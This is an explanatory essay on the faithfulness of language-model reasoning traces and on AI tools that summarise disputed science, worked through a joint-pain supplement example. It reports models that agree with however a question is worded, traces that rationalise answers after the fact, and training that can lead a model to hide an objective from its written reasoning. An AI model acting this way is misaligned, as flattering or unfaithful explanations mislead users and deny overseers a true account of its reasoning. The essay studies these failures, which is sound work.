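# Whether language models can show their reasoning and summarise disputed science, and whether their explanations are faithful

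## What a faithful explanation is

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developers first train it on an enormous body of writing, then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. People now use such models to read research for them, and they often want an explanation as well as an answer, including what the studies found, where they conflict, and why the answer favours one side. The model can write this explanation fluently, but even when the answer is right, the explanation can misreport the studies or how the model arrived at the answer.

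A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text a model writes before its final answer. Users can ask for one, and developers train reasoning models to write a long one without being asked. The way a model produces text does not guarantee that the trace is a record of its thinking, even though it reads like one.

### How a model comes to write about itself

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses all the tokens so far to compute a probability for each possible next token. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. A paragraph takes a hundred or more rounds.

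Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, describe a model M answering a question x in two steps. The model first draws a trace c from the question, c ~ M(· | x), and then draws the answer y from the question and the trace together, y ~ M(· | x, c). The question can therefore influence the answer through the trace or directly, since it is still part of the text when the model computes the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) bases its account on this distinction. Reasoning is faithful when the prompt influences the answer through the trace, and unfaithful when some of that influence bypasses the trace. A bypassed trace may still be a sound argument for the answer, even though it isn't how the model reached it.

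A language model produces a sentence such as "I compared the trials and found that they agree" by the same procedure as a sentence about the weather. It has no separate log of its computation to consult. Anything the sentence gets right about that computation must come from the text so far, or from internal activations (the numbers the network computes on the way to each token) that happen to carry the information. Researchers can stop a model, rewrite part of its reasoning trace and restart it. According to *Unreliable narrators* (2026), from the Canadian institute Amii, the restarted model cannot tell the altered trace from its own.

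A trace also differs in structure from the network's computation, because it is a single sequence of steps and the network does many things at once. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) give the example of 24 ÷ 3 in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*. The trace may describe long division, while inside the network one component may be retrieving a memorised fact, another placing the numbers in the eight times table and a third computing the quotient. The trace can then cover only one of several routes to the answer. They concede that most of the evidence for this parallel processing comes from smaller models.

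### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the standard definitions of two properties that researchers had been conflating. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process that led to the model's output. The paper shows why the difference matters with the example of a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because nothing about it gives the judge a reason to doubt it.

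People cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by reading it, however carefully. If they understood the model well enough for that, they would not need the explanation. Experts who rate explanations are therefore measuring plausibility. Showing that users make better decisions with explanations than without them does not establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlights reflect nothing about how the system decided.

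They also argued that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree. An explanation is shorter than the process it explains, so it leaves something out, and a critic who looks long enough will always find an input for which the explanation doesn't match the process. People using an explanation need to know whether it is faithful enough to rely on for their task and kind of input.

Barez and colleagues used the language model GPT-4o to classify 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought by what they claimed for it. In 21.7% of the papers, including 14 of the 35 medical ones, the main method or a safety argument depended on the chain of thought being a true account of the model's computation. The classification is rough. When people classified 100 of the papers by hand, their labels were within one level of GPT-4o's on a five-level scale 80% of the time, and the false-positive rate was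 14.3%. Even with a generous allowance for error, many systems depend on an assumption that their builders did not test.

### Three questions about one answer

Suppose a woman gives a model the abstracts of eight trials of a supplement for joint pain and asks, "This supplement works, doesn't it?" The model answers, "Yes, the trials agree." If she had asked, "This supplement doesn't work, does it?", the model would have agreed with that instead. Its answer depended on how she worded the question, but its explanation mentions only the trials.

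Whether the answer is right depends on how the supplement affects people's joints. Whether the summary is true to its sources depends on the eight abstracts, and whether the stated reasons drove the answer depends on what happened in the computer. One of these can be true without the others, as a few versions of the story show. In the last two versions, the wording made no difference.

| Version of the story | Right answer? | True to the sources? | Faithful reasons? |
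|---|---|---|---|
| The supplement works and all eight trials found a benefit, but the wording settled the answer | Yes | Yes | No |
| The supplement works, three of the eight trials found no benefit, and the wording settled the answer | Yes | No | No |
| The supplement does nothing; eight small, poor trials all found a benefit, and their results settled the answer | No | Yes | Yes |
| The supplement does nothing; the model misread three negative trials as positive, and that misreading settled the answer | No | No | Yes |

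The first version is the troublesome one, because the woman could look up every trial and find nothing wrong. She would discover the problem only by running the question again in reverse. The problem is real because the model might also say yes if she asked the same question about a useless supplement.

The middle column is source fidelity, the degree to which a summary reports what its sources report, with their limits and uncertainty. Specialists in automatic summarisation usually call this "faithfulness" too, which causes a lot of confusion. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) distinguishes two ways a summary can fail at it. The summary can garble what is in the source, as when a system called someone a "former London mayor" using terms from a news article that did not support the description. It can also add material from outside the source, which may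 even be true. *Improving Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization with Contrast Candidate Generation and Selection* (2021) describes a summary that correctly gave the number of fugitives in a news story as three, although the story never stated the number. Truth and source fidelity therefore need separate checks. In a summary of research, a true sentence that none of the cited trials supports still misleads readers about what those trials established.

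The supplement story is invented, but *This Treatment Works, Right?* (Yun, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measured something close to it. The study took trial abstracts from systematic reviews by Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical evidence, and built 6,614 pairs of questions about them, such as "Does X work for Y?" and "Does X not work for Y?" Eight models answered, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and a ninth judged which way each answer pointed. When a model received the same positive question twice, its two answers pointed the same way 76.2% of the time on average. When one question was positive and the other negative, the figure fell to 72.0%. This difference of about four points is statistically significant but not large, and about 24% of pairs disagreed even when the wording stayed the same. So wording changes some answers but not most, and a reader who sees only one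 answer can't tell whether the wording changed it.

### Incomplete and false explanations

The explanation "Yes, the trials agree" doesn't mention that the wording of the question influenced the answer. It is incomplete if the trial results were the main influence and the wording made the final difference, but false if the trial results had no influence. A false explanation of this kind is a post-hoc rationalisation, which *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) defines as steps constructed afterwards to justify a predetermined answer.

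Barez and colleagues break faithfulness into four conditions:

- Each step must be causally relevant. If a step could turn into its own negation and leave the answer unchanged, it was decoration.
- The conclusion must causally depend on the reasoning. Their example is a triangle with sides of 5, 12 and 13 cm. Put the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm" into the prompt, and a model may copy 32 into its last step without mentioning where the number came from.
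- The account must be complete, in that it discloses all the critical causes. It need not list every internal operation.
- The reasoning should be sound by ordinary standards. They do not apply this one strictly, since a model can reason badly and report it accurately, as in the last row of the table.

They then distinguish failures by severity, calling a reasoning trace "actively misleading" if it rationalises a biased answer, but "lossy, not false" if it leaves out a memorised shortcut while its steps still contribute to the answer. A lossy trace remains useful once someone has validated it.

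Zaman and Srivastava take this distinction much further. Many experiments plant a cue in the prompt and count a trace as unfaithful if the cue changed the answer but the trace does not mention it. In their view, such a test often detects compression, because a network that computes in parallel cannot put everything into a paragraph. A trace may also reflect a cue's influence without mentioning the cue. They do not claim that all traces are faithful, only that failing to mention a cue does not by itself prove a trace unfaithful.

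Part of this disagreement is over the word "faithful", since both sides accept that traces omit things. An omission matters if the missing information would change what the reader does with the answer. Someone choosing a supplement doesn't need to know how the network added up sample sizes, but she does need to know if the answer would have flipped had the question been asked differently. An explanation can therefore contain no false statements and still leave out something she needs. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports such cases without any planted cue. The traces gave no wrong cause but omitted an important part of the decision, so a reader could not have predicted from them what the model went on to do.

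Emphasis can also mislead. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), which classifies the ways models deceive, lists it separately from fabrication and omission. An argument may contain only valid points and still give too much weight to those in favour and too little to those against. In a summary of contested research, this may be the hardest fault to catch, because a reader who checks each sentence separately will find no error.

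### The comparison with people

People misreport their reasons too. The classic paper *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reports a study in which 52 shoppers judged four identical pairs of nylon stockings and picked the best. Shoppers preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position as a reason, and virtually everyone denied it when the interviewer asked about it directly.

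Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people asked for a cause judge what would be plausible instead of looking inward, and knit and weave are plausible reasons for liking stockings. The best evidence comes from a further study that compared participants with outsiders. Participants read a job applicant's file in which the experimenters had varied five details, rated her, and then reported how each detail had affected their ratings. Other people, who saw only a summary of the details, guessed at the effects. For ratings of her intelligence, the participants' reports correlated .94 with the true effects, and the outsiders' guesses correlated .98. For how much they liked her, the participants' reports correlated −.31. Participants were accurate only where common sense was too. This leads to a strict criterion that a report counts as awareness only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess.

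Nisbett and Wilson admitted that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish, and that their studies do not show that people can never report accurately. The psychologists Ericsson and Simon disputed their conclusion, and Hurlburt (1990), in *Sampling Normal and Schizophrenic Inner Experience*, treats the dispute as typical of a polarised field. Even so, Amii is too generous when it contrasts models with people thinking aloud and assumes that people's words match their thoughts in most circumstances. Nisbett and Wilson studied answers given seconds or minutes after the event, which differs from thinking aloud but closely resembles asking a model why it answered as it did.

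Researchers have since tested models against the outsider criterion, with mixed results. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) replaced each model's explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. In every model family tested, the model's own explanation was the better guide to its behaviour. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), however, cites work in which models' judgements about grammar tracked their own internal probabilities no better than those of other models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites a similar failure when models had to predict the randomness setting of their own output.

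Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, set a stricter standard: to introspect, a model must represent something about its own internal states. Explaining its behaviour better than an outsider could is not enough, because every computation in a model draws on those states, including sorting film reviews by sentiment, which is not introspection. In earlier experiments, researchers altered a model's activations directly, and the model sometimes reported the tampering. Singh and colleagues added trials in which only the prompt pushed the model towards a concept. Four openly available models often reported tampering in these trials too, which suggests that they were detecting something unusual rather than an intervention on their own states. Singh and colleagues could not run the test on the Claude models used in the original study. The evidence so far shows that a model's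 explanations can carry information about its behaviour that an outsider's lack, but not that the model inspects its own reasoning.

The comparison with people supports only the modest inference that a fluent, sensible reason is weak evidence about causes, whoever gives it. It does not show that models and people go wrong by the same mechanism, and Barez and colleagues, who draw the parallel, warn against reading it that way. It also does not excuse unfaithful explanations from models. Barez and colleagues point out that in critical fields, investigators can check a person's account against documents. Training can teach a model, by design or by accident, to leave an objective out of its written reasoning. Researchers may also examine a model's activations in ways that law and morals forbid with a person.

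### Why disputed science is a hard case

The perimeter of that triangle is 30 cm whatever the trace contains, and a user who doubts the trace can ignore it and check the sum. A user can't check the answer to a disputed scientific question this way, because the specialists disagree and the first of the three questions has no settled answer. Anyone willing to read the studies can answer the second, but that only helps to a point. A reader may learn from the abstracts that five trials found a benefit and three didn't, but not how much weight to give the three that didn't.

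That weighing decides the answer, and the reader has only the model's account of it, such as that the negative trials were short or the positive ones had better controls. These reasons may be good, but the reader can judge only whether they are plausible. In Jacovi and Goldberg's story of the highlighted words, users learned which highlights to trust because somebody could eventually mark the answers right or wrong. Even that crude protection is missing here, because nobody can mark the answers. Two people who lean opposite ways and phrase their questions accordingly may each come away with a respectable argument for what they already believed, drawn from the same eight trials.

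## How models are made to show their reasoning

Developers can get a language model to show its reasoning in several ways, and the written reasoning is much more closely connected to the answer in some than in others. A simple question about a trial of the joint-pain supplement helps to compare them. In the trial, 60 of the 150 people who took the supplement improved, as did 36 of the 120 who took a placebo. How many people would have to take the supplement for one more to improve? The rates are 40% and 30%, a difference of 10 percentage points, so the answer, which doctors call the number needed to treat, is 10.

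### Prompting for steps

The earliest method relies on a model's tendency to continue whatever pattern it finds in the text. The user puts a few solved problems into the prompt before the new one. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) wrote out the working in each solved problem, between the question and the answer. In one example, reprinted in *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 more cans, and the working starts from his original 5. The model then writes its own working before it answers the new problem.

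Given eight such examples, PaLM 540B, a large Google model, achieved the best accuracy then recorded on GSM8K, a collection of maths word problems. It beat a specially trained version of GPT-3 that used a second model to check its solutions. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, 2022) then showed that adding "Let's think step by step" before the answer, without any examples, substantially raised accuracy on arithmetic, symbolic and logical problems.

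With that sentence added to the supplement question, a model might write: "60 out of 150 is 40%. 36 out of 120 is 30%. The difference is 10 points, so 10 people must take it for one more to improve. Answer: 10." The model can use these percentages to compute the final "10", but it can also still get the answer directly from the question, and it may write the percentages only because worked solutions usually contain them. The gains in accuracy show that writing steps changes some answers, but they are weak evidence that it changed any particular one.

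Few people need this kind of prompt now. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for programmers, advised giving a clear goal and strong constraints without prescribing every intermediate step.

### Rewarding correct answers

Reasoning models write steps unprompted because of reinforcement learning. In this form of training, a model makes many attempts at a task, and the software adjusts it so that successful attempts become more likely. Given a maths question x, the model writes a trace c and an answer y, and a program compares y with the known solution. A right answer earns a reward r(y) of 1, and a wrong one earns 0. In the simplest version, the software then shifts the model's internal settings in the direction

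r(y) × [∇ log M(c | x) + ∇ log M(y | x, c)]

where M is the model's probability of writing one text after another, and ∇ marks the direction of change that raises it fastest. The first term in the bracket makes the trace more likely next time, and the second makes the answer more likely after that trace. The same reward multiplies both, and it depends only on the answer. Nobody marks the trace.

Training reinforces an idle remark in a successful trace as much as the step that solved the problem. But idle remarks appear about as often in failed attempts. The software usually subtracts the average reward first, so training makes the text of failed attempts less likely, and the effects on idle remarks roughly cancel. Steps that raise the chance of a right answer become more common.

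This training favours traces that help the model do its task, even if they describe its computation inaccurately or a person couldn't follow them. Some developers also reward traces for being readable or faithful, and users can ask for faithful reasoning in the prompt.

OpenAI says the traces range from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens. According to *Thinking*, Anthropic's guide to its Claude models, the model uses a trace to restate the question, try approaches, check intermediate results and abandon paths that fail.

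The supplement calculation would suit this training well because a program can check the answer. When trials conflict over whether the supplement works, a program can't check the answer, so a model reasoning about them probably relies in part on habits it learned from problems with known answers.

### Explaining the answer afterwards

A user can also let the model answer "10" first and then ask why. The explanation may match the step-by-step version word for word, but the model wrote "10" before any of it, so the written percentages cannot have contributed to the answer. The model may have computed the percentages internally, in which case the explanation is accurate, or it may have recognised a familiar type of problem and guessed. Either way, it writes the explanation from the question and the answer, and it would do the same if it had wrongly answered 12.

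Models also learn to explain from explanations that people wrote. *Multi-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (2024) repeats a warning that people may omit crucial steps from these explanations, or write them to convince others rather than to give the true causes of a decision.

A reasoning model may produce a long trace before its answer, and a later explanation could draw on that trace, but often the model no longer has it. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, makes open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. According to its guide, *思考模式* ("thinking mode"), the service leaves earlier traces out of later turns when a conversation involves no outside tools. Anthropic keeps them for its newer models and strips them for many older ones. OpenAI leaves them out by default for models released before GPT-5.6 and includes them for the GPT-5.6 family. Someone who asks "Why 10?"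 in a second message may therefore get an explanation from a model that no longer has its own working, and the reply may not indicate this.

Something similar can happen within a single reply. A reasoning model may reach the answer 10 in a hidden trace, then write a tidy solution for the user with 10 on the last line. The explanation appears before the answer on the screen, even though the model wrote it after reaching that answer.

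### Splitting the question

Another approach limits the text available to the model while it reasons. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) compares ordinary step-by-step prompting with two ways of breaking a question into sub-questions. In chain-of-thought decomposition, the model writes and answers the sub-questions in one continuous text, while in factored decomposition it answers each in a separate session. For the supplement, one session might contain only "What percentage is 60 of 150?" and another only "What percentage is 36 of 120?", and a last step would combine the results.

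The session that produces the 40% figure contains no mention of a supplement or of a user who hopes it works, so leading words in the original question can't affect that session directly. They can still affect which sub-questions the model asks and the last step, where the model has the original question again.

Factored decomposition produced the most faithful reasoning of the three methods but the least accurate answers. Chain-of-thought decomposition ranked second on both measures. The experiments tested one model on four question-answering tasks, and the paper acknowledges that better ways of measuring faithfulness could change its conclusions. The lower accuracy is unsurprising, since a session that excludes leading words also excludes useful context. That would matter in a scientific review, where one trial's puzzling result may make sense only alongside the results of the others.

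### Handing the problem to a solver

Lyu and colleagues proposed a stricter arrangement in 2023, under the name Faithful Chain-of-Thought. As *Multi-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models* describes it, the model translates the question into a formal language, and a separate stage then solves the translated problem. The formal language can be Python, an ordinary programming language, or a specialised one such as Datalog, for logic, or PDDL, for planning. For the supplement question, the model might write:

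```python
supplement = 60 / 150
placebo = 36 / 120
print(round(1 / (supplement - placebo)))
```

The computer runs these lines and prints 10. The text determines the answer, so changing 36 to 24 makes the computer print 5. The question can influence the printed number only through the program, whereas in step-by-step prompting it can also influence the answer directly, bypassing the written steps.

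*Logic-LM* (2023) uses the same design with logic solvers, and it claims that the reasoning is guaranteed to be faithful if the model formulates the problem correctly. This condition mixes faithfulness with correctness. If the model carelessly writes 36 / 150 in the second line, the computer prints 6, which is wrong, but the program still shows exactly how it got 6. A bad translation makes the program answer a different question from the one the user asked.

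The solver's result does not establish why the model wrote that program. If the model had already arrived at 10, it could write `print(10)` or, less obviously, choose a formula that gives 10. Any comments it adds to the code are ordinary explanation, because the computer skips them. The last stage of *Logic-LM* turns the solver's result back into everyday language, and when a language model does this, it can introduce new errors.

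Without a solver, formal notation ties the answer to the written reasoning no more closely than "Let's think step by step" does. *Improving Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Quasi-Symbolic Abstractions* (2025) gives a prompt that instructs the model to define the variables, translate the question into symbols and then solve it in symbols itself. The model generates every line, even though the result may look like a solver's output.

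### What users see in late 2026

Users of the leading commercial models mostly don't see the raw trace. The developers' guides describe what a model returns through its API, the interface that other companies' software uses to access the model. An app built on the API can show its users no more of the trace than the API returns.

| Developer | Raw trace | By default | On request |
|---|---|---|---|
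| OpenAI, hosted models | Hidden | The answer | A summary of the trace |
| Anthropic | Hidden | The answer on newer models; a summary as well on older ones when thinking is on | A summary of the trace |
| Google | Hidden | The answer | A summary of the trace |
| DeepSeek | Visible | The trace and the answer | The answer without a trace |

In November 2026, OpenAI's guide covered models up to GPT-6.2 Astra and described their reasoning as not visible to users, who still pay for every token of it. The June guide describes an option to request a summary of the reasoning, and documentation from Vercel, which resells access to models, shows the same request for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI does release the raw reasoning trace of its open-weight model, gpt-oss, and *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* contrasts this with the company's hosted models.

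Google's *Gemini thinking* described a similar arrangement in mid-2026. Gemini returns each stretch of reasoning as an encrypted record with an optional summary. The Japanese edition, *Gemini が考えています*, states that it returns only the final output by default.

Anthropic's guide is the most detailed. No setting returns the raw trace, which the company withholds to prevent misuse, and a different model writes the summary. On several recent Claude models, the service may refuse requests to put the internal reasoning into the answer, including prompts in the style of 2022 that ask for too much. Some of these models also write progress updates while using tools. Anthropic describes these updates as notes for the person watching, distinct from reasoning. But when a programmer asks for summaries, the updates and the summarised reasoning come back in the same format and, according to the guide, nothing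 distinguishes them.

A reader who sees only a summary of the trace relies on the summary being faithful to the trace and on the trace being faithful to what the model did. Anthropic says its summaries preserve the key ideas, but the guide includes no measurements of this, and a reader without the trace cannot check. If the trace of the supplement calculation shows that the model considered what the user wanted to hear, but the summary leaves this out, the reader will not learn of it.

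The raw trace also has gaps. DeepSeek's English guide, *Thinking Mode*, includes a sample exchange about the next day's weather in Hangzhou. The last part of the trace contains only a note that the result is in and that the model should share it. The answer gives the forecast and suggests a light jacket, which appears nowhere in the trace.

### Computing an answer and accompanying it

A sample prompt in Anthropic's guide asks for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. The summarised reasoning shows 1071 divided by 462 with a remainder of 147, then 462 divided by 147 with a remainder of 21, then 147 divided by 21 with no remainder. Each step after the first uses the remainder from the step before. If the model works this way, writing out the steps is part of the calculation, and an error in the first step would probably make the rest wrong.

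The question in OpenAI's sample is about the capital of France. The reasoning summary includes a note that this is a well-known fact, the idea of adding a hint of the city's charm, and a decision to be direct. The answer is one plain sentence. The model could surely have produced "Paris" without this reasoning, so the reasoning does little or nothing to compute the answer.

The form of a text doesn't show which kind it is. A strong model might not need the divisions it writes out, as with 24 ÷ 3. The harder the task, the more likely it is that the model relies on the trace, because a network performs a limited amount of computation for each token and a long calculation has to keep its intermediate results somewhere. A current model may not need to write anything down to calculate the supplement's number needed to treat.

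Even the question of whether the supplement works can be answered partly by calculation. The model could write a program that pools the results of all eight trials, and the pooled figure would depend only on that program. If the program left out the three trials that found no benefit, a reader who knew some Python could find the line that excluded them. But the reader would still have to rely on the model's own explanation of why it wrote that line.

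## How models are made to map agreement and dispute in a literature

A model can read eight abstracts at once, but a search for research on joint pain returns thousands of papers. Developers therefore build systems that fetch documents and then have a model write from them, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. Most of these systems write ordinary summaries. A dispute map is harder because it has to separate what a field agrees on from what is uncertain and what is contested, and give the evidence for each position.

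To map agreement and dispute in a literature, a system searches for papers, selects the relevant ones, extracts what each study claims and how it tested the claim, groups the studies by position, weighs the groups against each other, and writes up the result with citations. Each step can introduce its own kind of error, and readers of the finished text usually can't tell which step caused it.

### Searching and selecting

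*OpenScholar* (Asai, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that searches 45 million open-access papers, split into blocks of 250 words. A small neural network converts each block into a list of numbers, and blocks on similar subjects get similar numbers. The system converts the user's question in the same way and fetches the 100 closest blocks. A model also turns the question into keywords for Semantic Scholar, an academic search engine, and the system takes the ten most-cited papers for each keyword. A web search of academic sites adds ten more results.

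At this step, one side of a dispute may be left out because its papers are in journals that charge for access, or because the wording of the question steers the search away from them. For *AI Comes for Academics. Can We Rely on It?*, a writer at McGill University's Office for Science and Society spent several days in 2025 testing Consensus, a commercial tool that searches for papers and summarises them. The answer was sympathetic when he asked about the "benefits" of cupping, a traditional therapy that uses suction on the skin, but was much more sober and drew on different papers when he asked about the "scientific consensus" on it. Yun and colleagues gave each model the same abstracts however they worded the question, so their experiment could not detect this effect.

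OpenScholar narrows its results with another network, which reads the question alongside each passage and scores the passage's relevance. The system also considers citation counts and keeps at most three passages from any one paper. Highly cited papers therefore have an advantage in both the search and the selection. A large trial published last month has hardly any citations, so an older, smaller trial with a more exciting result may take its place.

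Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues (2024), in *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge*, give the model more control over the search. In their system, PaperQA2, the model can look at the search results, change the keywords and try again, or follow the citations to and from a useful paper. They tested it on 248 multiple-choice questions about obscure findings in recent papers, and it used about 14.5 papers per question. A version with a fixed sequence of actions was significantly less accurate. But the answer to each question was meant to appear in only one paper, so a good score shows that the system can find a particular fact, not that it finds both sides of an argument.

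### Extracting and grouping

In PaperQA2, a model summarises each promising passage in light of the user's question. The final answer draws on these summaries instead of the passages, so a mistake in a summary is hard to correct later. When Skarlinski and colleagues used smaller models to write the summaries, the system was less accurate than it was without summaries.

A dispute map needs the size, direction and uncertainty of the effect in each study, as well as who took part and what the comparison group received. In *SciDaSynth*'s user study, researchers who extracted data from papers were less than 90% accurate with each of the two systems they tried, even though the questions were simple. The models involved were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and current ones probably do better. According to *A Multimodal Literature Agent as Substrate for Autonomous Biology Research*, most literature systems also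 miss the figures, gels and tables in which biologists record their results.

Models usually group findings by topic. *Organized Literature Synthesis with Attribution* (2025) describes Scholar QA, in which a model extracts quotations from the selected passages, groups them under outline headings and writes the report. Headings such as "dosage" and "side effects" help readers find information, but they can separate two trials that contradict each other. To group findings by position, a model must recognise that two claims conflict, which is difficult when the studies use different measures or patients.

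Skarlinski and colleagues built ContraCrow, a variant of PaperQA2, to find claims that other papers contradict. A model lists the claims in a paper, about 35 on average, and PaperQA2 searches the literature for evidence against each one. It then rates each claim on a scale from 0 to 10, and a rating of 8 or more counts as a contradiction. In 93 biology papers, ContraCrow found an average of 2.34 contradictions per paper. For example, a 2010 study linked the protein LEF1 in colorectal tumours to longer survival, but a 2011 study linked it to shorter survival.

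Experts who read ContraCrow's evidence and reasoning agreed with 70% of the contradictions they checked. They were no more likely to agree with contradictions it rated 9 or 10 than with those it rated 8. In a harder test, five experts received the same 15 passages as ContraCrow but not its reasoning. They agreed with each other on 75.5% of claims but with ContraCrow on only 60.4%. Skarlinski and colleagues suspect that ContraCrow is overconfident. Its reasoning may also have persuaded some experts in the first test, although the two tests used different mixtures of claims.

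Even a real contradiction may not be a current dispute. ContraCrow flagged a 1985 claim that a protein called GBP occurs only in the fluid inside the cell, but later researchers found it in other parts of the cell too. Marking this claim as contested on a map of the literature would misrepresent ordinary progress as disagreement.

### Writing with citations

OpenScholar's model writes a draft with citations, lists up to three improvements, searches again if something is missing, and rewrites the draft. Finally, it looks for claims that still need support and inserts citations to suitable passages. A paper cited this way may support a claim without being its source, just as an explanation written after an answer may support the answer without being how the model reached it.

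*A two-stage RAG-LLM pipeline for roadmapping neuroscience research in operational environments* lists two other errors that a model can make when writing. It may attribute a finding to the wrong paper, or its summary may reflect what it learned in training more than the papers it retrieved. The second error is a particular risk with a famous controversy. The training data will contain many opinions about it, so the model could repeat the usual verdict and attach new citations to it.

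Summaries also vary from one run to the next. The McGill writer asked Consensus three times how safe acetaminophen (paracetamol) is during pregnancy. All three answers mentioned a possible link to problems in the child's development, but only one added that the illness the mother took the drug for might explain the link. The other two therefore didn't explain why researchers disagree about the risk.

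Both systems have changed since 2024. The OpenScholar paper appeared in *Nature* in February 2026. *Now in Nature*, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), describes how OpenScholar led to Scholar QA and then to the report-writing feature of Ai2's research assistant, Asta. A newer project, DR Tulu, searches in several stages to produce longer reports. Turner (2026) points out that GPT-4o, which OpenScholar outperformed in the published tests, was already outdated. According to Nature Asia (2026), OpenScholar's developers emphasise that systems based on language models cannot fully automate literature synthesis.

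White, Braza and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing PaperQA3* that this successor to PaperQA2 reads figures and tables as well as text, from a collection of more than 150 million papers and patents. Edison Scientific's *Agents* lists US clinical trial records as another source. These could be especially useful for mapping disputes, because a trial registry can include trials whose results never reached a journal.

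### Why counting papers misleads

Suppose there are now nine trials of the joint-pain supplement. Seven had 40 participants each, and each reports an effect of 0.70 with a standard error of 0.32. The other two had 1,600 participants each, and both report an effect of 0.00 with a standard error of 0.05. The effects are in standard deviations of the pain score, so 0.70 would be considerable relief. The standard error measures how far chance is likely to push a result from the truth. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if it is at least about two standard errors from zero, and each of the small trials meets this threshold. Counting the trials therefore gives seven to two in favour of the supplement.

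Reviewers who pool trials normally give each one a weight of 1 divided by the square of its standard error. This comes to about 9.8 for a small trial and 400 for a large one. The pooled effect is then

(7 × 9.8 × 0.70 + 2 × 400 × 0.00) / (7 × 9.8 + 2 × 400) ≈ 0.06

and its 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from −0.01 to 0.12. The two large trials supply 92% of the weight, which is also their share of the participants. On this calculation the supplement does little or nothing.

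The calculation assumes that all nine trials measured the same effect, which is hard to believe when the results are this far apart. A random-effects model assumes that the true effect differs from trial to trial and estimates the average. The most common version first estimates the variance of the true effects (about 0.046 here) and adds it to the squared standard error of every trial. The weights become about 7 for a small trial and 21 for a large one, so the seven small trials together now outweigh the two large ones.

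| Method | Result | What a reader might conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Counting trials | 7 of 9 in favour | It works |
| Precision-weighted mean | 0.06 (−0.01 to 0.12) | It does little or nothing |
| Random-effects mean | 0.37 (0.16 to 0.58) | It gives a moderate benefit on average |

A model could report any row of this table with accurate citations, but no single row shows what the reader most needs to know, which is that the small and large trials disagree. The small trials may have used a higher dose or treated sicker patients. They may also have been less carefully run, for example if participants could guess who had received the placebo.

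Alternatively, journals may have published only the small trials that worked. With a standard error of 0.32, a trial needs an effect of at least 0.63 to be significant, so the published small trials would report large effects even if the supplement were useless. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation. If the true effect were zero, only about one small trial in 40 would reach significance in the supplement's favour by chance, so seven successes would imply more than 250 unpublished failures.

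Consensus has a display like the first row of the table. For yes-or-no questions, its Consensus Meter shows how many papers point to "yes", "possibly", "mixed" or "no". The McGill writer asked Consensus whether ivermectin, a drug for parasites, can treat cancer. According to the accompanying text, there was not enough evidence in humans, but the meter showed mostly support. He saw similarly skewed displays for several other questions, including whether craniosacral therapy relieves chronic pain. He objected that the meter covers only a few papers and does not seem to account for their quality.

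McGill OSS printed no reply from the company to this criticism. The article quotes a guarantee from the company's website that every paper Consensus cites is real, but this doesn't address how the meter weighs those papers. According to the University of British Columbia's wiki, Consensus labels papers by study type and journal reputation, and users can consult these labels when deciding what to read. The labels provide some of the information needed for a better judgement, but someone who only glances at the meter won't see them. The McGill test was one writer's trial, mostly of the free mode, which summarises up to ten abstracts. The company may have changed the display since.

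### Scales that experts use

Experts who assess a literature can report its strength without relying on a count of papers. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, asks its authors to rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, based on its type, amount, quality and consistency. They also rate the agreement as low, medium or high, then combine the two ratings into a level of confidence, from very low to very high.

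Separate scales for evidence and agreement let a reader distinguish a question that few people have studied from one that many have studied with conflicting results. Confidence may be low in both cases, but the first needs more studies, while the second needs an explanation of the conflict. The scales overlap a little, because inconsistent results count against the evidence rating and also tend to lower agreement.

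GRADE, a scheme that medical reviewers use, rates how certain they are that the true effect is close to the estimate. The levels are high, moderate, low and very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high and evidence from observational studies at low. Reviewers then lower the rating for any of five reasons:

- the studies have a serious risk of bias
- their results are inconsistent
- they studied different people, treatments or outcomes from those in the question
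- their estimates are imprecise
- some studies have probably gone unpublished

Reviewers can also raise the rating, mainly for observational studies, for instance when the effect is very large. The nine supplement trials would start at high, lose a level for inconsistency, and perhaps lose another for suspected unpublished trials, which would leave the rating at low. Experiments on cancer cells or mice would lose at least one level if the question were about patients. The Consensus display for ivermectin lacked this kind of adjustment.

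A model can use either scale if its prompt contains the definitions. Both require judgement, and two competent reviewers may disagree about whether a problem is serious enough to lower the rating by a level. GRADE's main advantage for a dispute map is that reviewers must give a reason for each change, which a reader can check against the studies.

### Two attempts at mapping a live dispute

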